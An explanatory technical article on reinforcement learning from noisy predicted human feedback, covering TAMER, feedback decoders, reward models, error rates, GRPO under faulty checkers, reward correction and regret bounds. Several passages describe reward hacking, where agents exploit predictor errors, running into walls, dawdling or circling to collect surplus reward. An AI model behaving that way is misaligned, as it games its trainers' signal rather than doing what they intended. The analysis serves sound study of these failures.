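# Learning from noisy predicted human feedback

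## How an agent learns from feedback it has to predict

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores for its behaviour. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the scores. When nobody knows how to write such a rule, a person can watch the program and judge its behaviour instead. Learning from predicted human feedback adds a model that estimates the person's judgements, and the program trains on those estimates. The model may use the person's face or brain activity, or it may use only the program's behaviour, after being fitted to earlier ratings. In both cases some of the estimates are wrong, and the program can learn the wrong behaviour from them.

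### The basic terms, with a game character

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) asked 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum to train a character in Infinite Mario, a research version of Super Mario Bros. The visitors pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad.

The program that controls Mario is the *agent*. At each short time step, it receives a description of the *state*: how fast Mario is moving, whether a pit or a monster is near, and how far away it is. The agent then takes one of twelve *actions*, each combining a direction (left, right or none) with jumping or not and sprinting or not. The agent learns by changing its *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. After each action comes the *reward*, a single number. The game's standard scoring could supply it, with +100 for finishing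 a level, +1 for a coin or a dead monster, −10 for dying and −0.01 for every step. In the museum, the two keys supplied it instead, as +1 and −1.

A reward covers one step, while a policy has to do well over many. The *return* adds up the rewards from some step *t* onwards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less the agent values later rewards than immediate ones. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, while at γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps later keeps about 37% of its value. Suppose Mario can grab a coin now but will then land in front of a monster. Under the game's own scoring, an agent with γ = 0 takes the coin, but with γ = 0.99 the likely death outweighs it.

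*Direct feedback* is an evaluation that a person gave, such as a keypress, a star rating, or a choice between two outputs. *Predicted feedback* is a model's estimate of the evaluation a person would give, used as the agent's reward.

### Why predict at all

The most obvious reason to predict feedback is that people stop giving it long before agents have enough. In the museum, where sessions lasted at most fifteen minutes, feedback became more frequent early in training and then dropped steeply. In Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), most people training a Tetris agent had stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could make it play any better. The wording of the instructions also affects how much feedback people give. In *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, students told to reward or punish if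 they felt it necessary gave less feedback than students in an earlier experiment who were told to respond whenever the agent had made a good or bad move.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) estimates that deep reinforcement learning needs tens of millions of frames of experience to learn Atari video games. A person scoring one frame a second, day and night, would take 116 days to reach ten million. A model that has learned from a few thousand steps of play that a person has scored can score every later step without further human effort.

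The other reason an agent has to predict feedback is that people produce some signals without deliberate effort. An error-related potential is a pattern in an EEG (a recording of electrical activity from the scalp) that appears after someone notices a mistake. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) recommends it as a source of reward because it arises involuntarily and does not interrupt the task. But a model must first convert the EEG signal into an evaluation.

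### TAMER, step by step

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", is the classic method for learning from keypresses, and Knox and Stone introduced it in the 2009 paper. It assumes that the trainer has in mind some function $R_H(s,a)$ that gives a value to each action *a* in each state *s*, and it fits a model to that function. In the simplest version the model is linear:

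$$\hat R_H(s,a) = \mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\phi}(s,a)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ is a list of features, for example "there is a pit ahead and Mario jumps", and $\mathbf{w}$ holds a weight for each feature. Li and colleagues used a *model tree*, which uses a series of tests to sort situations into branches, each with its own linear formula. Most of the Mario features are yes-or-no, and only some matter in any one situation.

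Then there is the delay. By the time a person has judged a jump and pressed the key, Mario has moved on, and the keypress has to find its way back to the jump. TAMER assumes a probability density *f* for the reaction time and gives each earlier step a *credit*, the probability that the keypress was about that step:

$$c_k = \int_{t_{k-1}}^{t_k} f(x)\,dx$$

The limits are the times from the end and the start of step *k* to the keypress. Knox and Stone tried this on Mountain Car, a benchmark in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Each step lasts about 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. A step that ends just as the key is pressed gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each, for a total of 1. In Tetris, the agent took less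 than one action a second, so this was unnecessary and the last piece got all the credit for a keypress.

The update comes next. TAMER averages the features of the recent steps, using the credits as weights, into one vector $\mathbf{x}$. It compares the keypress *h* with the model's prediction for that vector, and moves the weights to shrink the difference:

$$\delta = h - \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,\delta\,\mathbf{x}$$

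This is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12(h-\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x})^2$, with α as the step size. As an invented example, suppose Mario was jumping a pit during exactly the two steps with credit 0.375 each, so the pit-jump feature has the value 0.75 in $\mathbf{x}$. If its weight is 0.4 and no other feature is active, the model predicts 0.3. The trainer presses "good", so *h* is 1 and the error is 0.7. With α = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.75, to roughly 0.45. The next time Mario stands before a pit, the model predicts a slightly higher reward for jumping.

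Later versions handle the credit differently. Li and colleagues divided the keypress itself, so that each step gets its share of the +1 or −1 as a label, and shares from several keypresses add up. The labels are therefore graded even though the keys are not, and three quick presses mean more than one. Warnell and colleagues replaced the linear formula with a neural network that reads the screen. They kept *h* whole for every recent step and multiplied each step's squared error by its credit:

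$$\ell = c\,\big[\hat R_H(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

The designer must also decide how the agent treats silence from the trainer. The 2009 algorithm skips the update when the trainer presses no key, because the trainer may be distracted, or may be satisfied and have left. In the maze experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), the model updated at every step, so silence counted as a reward of zero.

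### Choosing actions with the model

In its original form, TAMER uses γ = 0, so it ignores future reward and takes whichever action has the highest $\hat R_H(s,a)$. It doesn't need to look ahead because the person giving feedback already has. Someone who presses "bad" while Mario runs at a pit has taken the fall into account. Knox and colleagues therefore compare human reward to a noisy, slightly late sample of the expected return. Deliberate exploration is also mostly unnecessary, since repeated punishment lowers the predicted reward of the top-ranked action until another action ranks higher.

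With γ = 0, large prediction errors also do no harm as long as $\hat R_H$ ranks the actions available in each state in the same order as $R_H$. For example, the policy doesn't change if every prediction is half a point too high.

A discount factor near 1 takes this tolerance away. The agent then computes long-run values from the predicted rewards,

$$Q(s,a) = \hat R_H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

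where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of landing in state *s′*, and picks the action with the highest *Q*. Now the sizes of the predictions count, and so does the zero point, because people are generous. In older data from Tetris and Mountain Car, Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total. If going round in circles earns 0.5 a step on average, then at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 50, and finishing the level puts an end to the income. They took the fitted models of nineteen Mountain Car trainers and let agents learn from each at various discount factors. At γ = 1 all nineteen ended with the worst possible performance, and at 0.99 eighteen did.

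Those trainers had been working with agents at γ = 0 and might have pressed differently at other discount factors. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment, in a small maze, where people trained agents at the discount factor being tested. Success again fell as γ rose. The problem largely disappeared when they made the task continuous, with the agent moving from the goal straight back to the start and collecting reward as before. The problem can arise without any prediction error, because even a model that reproduced the trainer's keypresses perfectly would send the agent round in circles if the keypresses along the circle added up to more than zero.

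Within its limits, TAMER learns very quickly. In Knox and Stone's comparison, Tetris agents trained by nine people cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game, when the other methods cleared five or almost none. The best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mario, a TAMER agent trained by one of the researchers reached 120 points in 12 episodes, while an ordinary reinforcement learning method took about 500.

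TAMER learns from a trainer's keypresses, but it chooses every action using $\hat R_H$, a least-squares estimate of what the trainer would press. It would keep choosing actions this way if the trainer left. The usual description of TAMER as learning from direct feedback is therefore only partly true. Regression on human feedback has been part of the field's standard method since 2009.

### The two places where prediction enters

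When a camera records the trainer's face instead of her pressing keys, a *feedback decoder* has to turn her smile into a +1. A feedback decoder is a model that infers a person's evaluation from a signal of that person. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* uses one that classifies short video clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes another, which uses EEG to estimate the probability that the person has just perceived an error, then converts that probability into a continuous reward. How well a decoder works depends a good deal on the person. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used a separate decoder for each of twelve people, and for some of them the decoder worked only moderately well.

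A *reward estimator*, such as TAMER's $\hat R_H$, predicts the evaluation from the agent's situation and behaviour alone. Researchers working on language models usually call it a *reward model*, where the situation is the user's request and the behaviour is the answer. Unlike a decoder, an estimator can keep making predictions after the person leaves, including for situations that no person ever judged.

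Many systems use both, with the decoder's output as training data for the estimator, and then their errors can add up. Write $D(s,a)$ for the evaluation that the decoder reports on average when the agent does *a* in *s*. Then

$$\hat R_H - R_H = (\hat R_H - D) + (D - R_H)$$

The first bracket is the estimator's error in fitting the decoder's reports, and the second is the decoder's error in predicting the trainer's feedback. Suppose the trainer would give +1 for a jump over a pit, but she grimaces with concentration at every pit, so the decoder reports only +0.2 on average. Suppose also that the estimator has seen few pits and generalises from clumsy jumps elsewhere, which lowers its estimate by another 0.3. The estimate is then −0.1, so a good jump looks bad. Either error alone would have left the estimate positive. The two errors can also cancel, but not reliably. More data will reduce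 the estimator's error but not the decoder's, which a better estimator will reproduce more accurately.

### Three ways to fit a predictor

*Regression* fits numerical values. With $x_i$ for the input (a behaviour, or a recording of the person), $y_i$ for the evaluation and $\hat r$ for the predictor, the usual loss is the mean squared error:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac1N \sum_i \big(\hat r(x_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

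The prediction that minimises it is the average evaluation for that input. If half the trainers would press "good" and half "bad", the ideal prediction is 0.

*Classification* fits categories. For the two categories good ($y_i = 1$) and bad ($y_i = 0$) the model outputs a probability $p(x_i)$ of good, and the standard loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\frac1N \sum_i \big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big]$$

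Classification and regression can provide the same information here. A classifier outputs the probability $p$ that the feedback is good, and a regression on labels of +1 and −1 ideally outputs $2p-1$, which is the same probability on a different scale. (Li and colleagues trained their face classifier on squared error.) How the system uses the output matters much more. If it rounds the probability to "good" or "bad", a 51% case and a 99% case give the agent the same reward. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* criticizes earlier EEG work for this, because it often treated the brain signal as binary.

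*Pairwise fitting* needs no scores at all, only choices between two behaviours. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the Bradley-Terry model as the prevalent way of learning from such choices. It supposes that a person prefers behaviour $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with the probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\big)}$$

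where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a stretch of behaviour. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison and a lead of 2 an 88% chance, so the model allows for people who are inconsistent. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\frac1N \sum_i \log P(\tau^i_{\text{chosen}} \succ \tau^i_{\text{rejected}})$$

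The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 0.5 to the reward of every step does not change the comparison between two stretches of equal length. The data therefore do not determine the zero point of the reward. This is harmless for an agent with γ = 0, but it can be disastrous for an agent with γ = 1 that decides when its episode ends, as the circling agents showed.

### Three kinds of error

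A *random error* does not depend on the situation or the behaviour, given the true evaluation. A decoder makes random errors if it flips one evaluation in ten both at pits and on flat ground. The rates of these errors determine how much of the difference between good and bad behaviour remains in the reward.

A *systematic error* depends on some property of the situation or the behaviour. The grimace at the pit is an example, because the decoder scores one kind of good move too low every time it occurs.

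An *exploitable error* is a systematic error in the agent's favour that the agent can learn to cause. Suppose the trainer laughs whenever Mario runs head first into a wall, and the decoder interprets laughter as approval. Training will then teach Mario to run into walls. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term *reward hacking* for behaviour that earns high reward by exploiting such an error, and they note that an agent may also learn to exploit mistakes in the judgement of the people giving feedback. The grimace can discourage the agent from jumping, but it gives the agent no reward to exploit.

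### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical analysis can show how an assumed kind of error affects a policy, but not whether real predictors make that kind of error. Simulations with added errors measure the damage where the true reward is known, though the experimenter still chooses the errors. Replaying recorded training uses real people's feedback, but the people in the recording cannot react to the new agent. Experiments with decoded signals include the errors of real decoders. Studies of human ratings can show how noisy the direct feedback was and whether an estimate improves on it. Tests against a trusted reward give the best evidence about exploitable errors, because an experimenter can watch the predicted and trusted scores diverge during training. Deployed systems show the effect on actual users, mostly without a true reward for comparison.

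## What theory says about random prediction errors

Random errors usually slow learning without changing what the agent learns. One exception concerns the kind of step-by-step feedback that TAMER's trainers give.

### Zero-mean noise on a numerical reward

Suppose a predictor reports the true reward plus some noise, $\tilde r = r + \varepsilon$, and the noise averages zero in every state and for every action. The expected return of a policy is a sum of expected rewards, so the noise drops out:

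$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t\Big]$$

Every policy keeps its expected return, and the best policy is still the best, however large the noise is.

Random prediction errors increase the number of samples the agent needs. The agent has to estimate average rewards, and the average of *n* rewards with standard deviation σ has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the true rewards for an action have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the predictor adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the variance rises from 0.25 to 1.25. The agent then needs five times as many tries to estimate that action's average reward equally well.

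Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, reaches the best policy under such conditions. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each *Q(s,a)* and, after every step, moves it a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. These fractions must shrink slowly enough that the estimates can still move any distance ($\sum \alpha = \infty$), but fast enough that the noise averages out ($\sum \alpha^2 < \infty$). The proof is for a corrected reward, described below, but it only requires the reward to have the right mean and stay within bounds, so it also covers bounded zero-mean noise.

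### Binary rewards and the signal factor J

Errors in a binary reward can't average zero. If the true reward $r^*$ is 1 for good behaviour and 0 for bad, an error can only lower the first and only raise the second. The *false positive rate* $\rho_+$ is the share of bad behaviour that the predictor rewards, and the *false negative rate* $\rho_-$ is the share of good behaviour that it fails to reward. On average, then, the agent observes

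$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*=1] = 1-\rho_-, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*=0] = \rho_+$$

The gap between the two used to be 1 and is now $1-\rho_+-\rho_-$. This number is the *signal factor J*, and it lets one formula cover both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + J\, r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, good behaviour earns 0.7 on average and bad behaviour earns 0.2. *J* is 0.5, so the average difference in reward is half the true difference. Statisticians call *J* Youden's index, which comes from a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests.

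A decoder with higher accuracy can have a lower *J*. Suppose a trainer approves of 90% of what Mario does. A decoder that always reports "good" is right 90% of the time, but its false positive rate is 1, so *J* is 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. A decoder with both error rates at 0.2 is right only 80% of the time but has a *J* of 0.6. Since trainers tend to give more praise than blame, reported accuracy can easily overstate how useful a decoder is to the agent.

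A smaller gap takes more samples to detect. The number needed grows roughly as $1/J^2$, so it is four times as large at *J* = 0.5 as at *J* = 1. The same factor appears in an upper bound that Wang and colleagues derived for a version of Q-learning.

### Learning when J is above, at or below zero

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how the value of *J* affects a whole training run. They studied language models trained on pass-or-fail marks from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program. The algebra would be the same if each mark were a prediction of a person's approval.

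The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a score. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's *advantage*. It then makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

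Let *p* be the probability that the model writes a bad answer. The checker then passes a share $q = 1-\rho_- - Jp$ of all answers, and the marks have a standard deviation of $\sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by $J/\sigma(p)$. Rad and colleagues replaced the random updates with their averages, which physicists call a mean-field approximation, and treated training steps as continuous time. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, they obtained

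$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. One factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from the policy gradient, which needs both good and bad answers to compare. The other comes from the function that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities, because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the score changes.

Everything on the right apart from *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines which way *p* moves. When *J* is above 0, *p* falls towards 0 and the model learns. When *J* is 0, *p* stays where it is, apart from random drift. When *J* is below 0, the checker passes bad answers more often than good ones, and *p* rises towards 1. A model that never writes a good answer stays at *p* = 1 whatever *J* is, because training has no good answers to amplify.

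Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive *J* as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training at *J* = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps, but their equation implies a larger slowdown. Dividing by σ(*p*) speeds up the end of training when the marks are clean, because σ(*p*) shrinks to 0 as the answers improve. False negatives keep σ(*p*) above 0, because even a perfect model fails some checks. For error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the equation implies that the noisy run takes about 2.4 times as long as the clean one to get from 50% bad answers to 10%, and about five times as long to get from 50% to 1%. If training stops on a fixed schedule, the slower rate also means a worse final policy.

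Noise can lower the final success rate even with unlimited training if the designer adds a *KL penalty*, a common term that keeps the policy close to the model as it was before training. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the policy then settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would with clean marks. The errors weaken the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty, so the policy ends up closer to where it started. For example, if a model gets half its answers right before training and the penalty weight is 2, their formula gives about 76% right answers with clean marks and about 62% with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3. The noisy result is still better than 50%, and they proved that training brings some improvement at any positive *J*. Rad and colleagues found much the same when they put a KL penalty into their own equation, so their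 slogan applies to training without one.

### False positives and false negatives at equal J

A strict checker that passes no bad answers but fails 70% of good ones has a *J* of 0.3, and so does a lenient checker that passes every good answer but also 70% of bad ones. Their values of *dp/dt* can still differ, because σ(*p*) depends on how many answers pass.

Early in training, when perhaps 90% of answers are bad, the strict checker passes 3% of them and σ is 0.17. The lenient checker passes 73% and σ is 0.44. GRPO divides by σ, so the model learns about 2.6 times as fast from the strict checker. Once 90% of answers are good, it learns faster from the lenient checker by the same factor. False positives therefore slow learning more while the agent is bad at its task, and false negatives slow it more when the agent is nearly perfect.

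Rad and colleagues measured a somewhat better result with false negatives than with false positives at *J* = 0.3. They cite their formula for the end of training as support, but that formula implies the opposite. The share of bad answers eventually falls as $1/t^2$ without false negatives, but only as $1/t$ with them. The early-training explanation fits better, since their model solved only about 13% of the validation problems at the start and trained for two passes over the data.

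The difference in average speed comes from dividing by σ. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by σ, and El Mansouri and colleagues showed that noise then scales the average update by exactly *J*, whether the errors are false positives or false negatives. A designer may still worry more about false positives because an agent can sometimes learn to produce them, but such errors are no longer random.

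### Episodes of different lengths

The constant $\rho_+$ in the formula for the observed reward has not affected the direction of learning so far. GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. The constant is also harmless if every policy collects the same number of rewards.

But suppose that the predictor scores every step and that the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Without discounting, an episode of *T* steps has the expected observed return

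$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde G] = J\,\mathbb{E}[G] + \rho_+\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

and a policy can collect more of the constant by making its episodes longer. Here is a small invented example with the same error rates as before, 0.2 and 0.3. Mario can finish a level in three good steps, or he can dawdle for ten steps, of which two are good and eight are bad.

| Policy | Good steps | Bad steps | True return | Expected observed return |
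|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 |
| Dawdle | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.0 |

An agent that maximises the observed return will take unnecessary extra steps here, even though *J* is well above zero and the errors are random. More data only reinforces the wrong choice. The agent prefers the slower behaviour whenever $\rho_+$ times the number of extra steps exceeds *J* times the true return it gives up. In this example, the first quantity is 1.4 and the second is 0.5.

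The constant can also favour short episodes. If the rewards are +1 and −1, like those for the keys in the museum, the constant is $\rho_+-\rho_-$, which is negative when false negatives are more common. CartPole, a benchmark in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, gives a reward of +1 for every step until the pole falls. Wang and colleagues randomly changed some of those rewards to −1. If 70% of them change, the average reward per step is −0.4, and an agent does best by dropping the pole at once. The agents they trained on the raw noisy rewards at that rate averaged between 12 and 57 steps out of a possible 200.

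Knox and Stone's circling agents had the same problem, except that their surplus reward came from generous trainers instead of from the predictor's errors. Setting γ to 0 or making the task continuous helps here too.

### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, a designer can undo the distortion. Solving the formula for $r^*$ and putting the observed reward in place of its average gives

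$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_+}{J}$$

Wang and colleagues adapted this correction from earlier work on training classifiers with wrong labels. With error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, an observed 1 becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6, and an observed 0 becomes (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4. The averages come out right:

$$\text{good: } 0.7 \times 1.6 + 0.3 \times (-0.4) = 1, \qquad \text{bad: } 0.2 \times 1.6 + 0.8 \times (-0.4) = 0$$

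In the example with Mario, finishing is worth 3 again and dawdling is worth 2.

However, the corrected reward is noisier. Its two possible values are 1/*J* apart, so its standard deviation is 1/*J* times that of the raw reward. It rises from 0.46 to 0.92 for good behaviour and from 0.40 to 0.80 for bad behaviour. If the error rates were 0.4 and 0.5, *J* would be 0.1, the corrected rewards would be 6 and −4, and the agent would have to detect a true difference of 1 in noise with a standard deviation of about 5. The correction multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it adds no information. It is undefined at *J* = 0 but works when *J* is negative, because dividing by a negative *J* restores the correct order of the rewards.

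Wang and colleagues suggest mixing raw and corrected rewards when the variance is too high. In this example, an equal mix gives rewards of 1.3 and −0.2, which vary less than the corrected rewards, but bad behaviour then receives an average reward of 0.1 instead of 0. That may be more tolerable in a short task than in a long one.

With more than two levels of reward, such as star ratings, a *confusion matrix* **C** replaces the two error rates. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the predictor reports level *j* when the true level is *i*. Let **R** list the true values of the levels and $\hat{\mathbf R}$ the corrected values to pay for each report. The corrected values have the right averages if $\mathbf{C}\hat{\mathbf R} = \mathbf R$, so the designer inverts the matrix:

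$$\hat{\mathbf R} = \mathbf C^{-1}\mathbf R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of this matrix is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5, which is *J* again.

With three or more levels, random errors can change the best action even in a one-step task. Suppose bad, fair and good behaviour are worth 0, 1 and 2, and a decoder gets the first two right but reports good behaviour as bad 60% of the time. Good behaviour then averages 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, less than fair behaviour. The inverse matrix corrects this by assigning 5 to each report of "good", which brings the average back to 2. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Narrower intervals lose less detail but require more matrix entries to be estimated, such as 289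 for the 17 intervals they used in one task. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) also uses intervals, but its noise model keeps the observed rewards continuous. It too covers perturbations that change which policy is best.

GRPO completely cancels the binary correction, because subtracting a constant from every mark and dividing by *J* has no effect once the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide the corrected marks by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true marks would have. If half the answers are good and the error rates are 0.2 and 0.3, the corrected marks have a variance of 0.99, of which 0.74 comes from the errors. Subtracting that leaves 0.25, so the algorithm divides by 0.5 instead of about 1, which doubles the update.

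In a one-step task with binary rewards, uniform error rates and no penalty, the correction only makes the updates larger, which a higher learning rate would also do. The correction is more useful when errors change what the agent learns, as they do with a KL penalty, episodes of different lengths or several levels of reward.

### What the correction needs

The designer has to know the error rates. The direct way to find them is to run the predictor on examples whose true evaluation is known and count its mistakes. El Mansouri and colleagues calculated how many examples this takes. To estimate *J* to within a relative error δ, with a probability of at least 1 − *h*, it is enough to have

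$$m \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{h}$$

good examples and as many bad ones. At *J* = 0.5, an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 of each. The formula is cautious, but for human feedback those are numbers of evaluations that somebody has to give. In their own experiments with school mathematics problems they used 747 of each, which guarantees *J* to within about 18% for one reward model and 24% for another. They made the bad examples by altering numbers in correct answers, and a model's real mistakes may be harder to spot.

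A wrong estimate of *J* only rescales the reward, but a wrong estimate of $\rho_+$ leaves part of the constant in place. If the designer believes the false positive rate is 0.15 when it is 0.2, and estimates the false negative rate correctly, each bad step still earns about 0.09 on average. Dawdling for ten steps is then worth 2.7, so Mario finishes the level, but with four more bad steps, dawdling would again earn more than finishing.

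Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, set aside a third of their tasks for this kind of calibration. Their agent operates desktop software, and a second model judges from the final screenshot whether the task is done. They estimated the judge's error rates separately for Windows, macOS and Linux because it made different mistakes on each. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. One requires only the false negative rate, which they estimate during training. It reweights the terms of the policy gradient so that the average update points in the right direction.

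Wang and colleagues' algorithm needs no labelled examples. It collects many observed rewards for the same state and action, treats the most frequent one as the true reward, and counts how often the others differ from it. This works only if the most common observed reward is correct and the true reward for that state and action never varies. Human feedback often fails the second condition. When one trainer approves of a jump and another doesn't, the algorithm can't distinguish their disagreement from a decoder error.

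The theory also assumes that each prediction has a new random error. A face decoder roughly meets this assumption because every recording of the trainer is a little different. A reward estimator with fixed weights always gives the same behaviour the same score, so its error doesn't average out when the agent repeats that behaviour. The theory can still be a fair approximation if the errors are spread evenly over many different behaviours, and El Mansouri and colleagues saw accuracy rise when they applied their correction to fixed reward models.

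Finally, the error rates have to stay the same while the agent changes, and in practice they may not. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so its false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If its false negative rate stayed at 0.1 and a designer kept correcting with the old rates, a wrong answer would earn 0.88 on average and a right one 1, leaving little difference between them. The same checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest. Using a single false negative rate for all problems therefore corrects too little on the hard ones and too much on the easy ones.

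## Why a predictor that is accurate on average can still produce a bad policy

The errors of a fixed reward predictor do not average out, so the damage they cause depends on which behaviours they affect. An agent searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, and a behaviour may score highest only because the predictor overrates it.

### When the predictor is never far off

Suppose that every predicted reward is within ε of the true one, in every state and for every action. Write $V(\pi)$ for the true expected return of a policy π and $\hat V(\pi)$ for its expected return under the predicted rewards. The two can differ by ε on the first step, by γε on the second, and so on, so for every policy

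$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le \varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the predicted one. Then

$$V(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat V(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \hat V(\hat\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V(\hat\pi) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

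The middle step holds because no policy has a higher predicted return than $\hat\pi$. The *regret*, the true return an agent loses by following $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi^*$, is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) proved this bound in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* for agents that move between tasks with different rewards. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) states the inequality for a single policy as a separate lemma. The algebra is the same when one reward is a prediction of the other.

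If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. An agent can lose the full 10. Suppose it can circle in one of two loops, with true rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 per step, and the predictor estimates both at 0.50. If the agent chooses the worse loop, it loses 0.1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10.

At γ = 0, as in the original TAMER, the bound is 0.1 out of a possible 1. This is the same proportion, but a single large error can mislead the agent only in states where the overrated action is available, because a myopic agent compares only its immediate actions. With γ = 0.99, an error can attract the agent from many steps away. Suppose the agent is earning a true reward of 0.8 per step, worth 80 in the long run, and the predictor assigns a reward of 1 to a worthless state twenty unrewarded steps away. The predicted return of going there and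 staying is $0.99^{20} \times 100 \approx 82$, so the agent leaves.

### Average error and the largest error

A designer rarely knows ε. Regression minimises the average squared error on recorded examples, and that average can be low even when the error on some inputs is very large.

Suppose a one-step task has 1,000 possible behaviours. The predictor scores 999 of them correctly, and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.95. The last behaviour is worth 0, but the predictor scores it at 1. The average absolute error is only 0.001, and a random test set of 100 behaviours would miss the bad one nine times out of ten. But the agent picks the behaviour with the highest predicted score, so it gets 0 when the best behaviour is worth 0.95. If the same total error were spread evenly over all 1,000 behaviours, each prediction would be off by 0.001 and the agent could lose at most 0.002.

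An equally large error in the other direction would hardly matter. If the predictor scored the best behaviour at 0, the agent would take the next best and lose about 0.001. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a general bound that captures this asymmetry. Let *f(x)* be the true value of an option, $\hat f(x)$ its predicted value, $x^*$ the truly best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest prediction. A slightly simplified form of their bound is

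$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \big[f(x^*) - \hat f(x^*)\big] + \max_x \big[\hat f(x) - f(x)\big]$$

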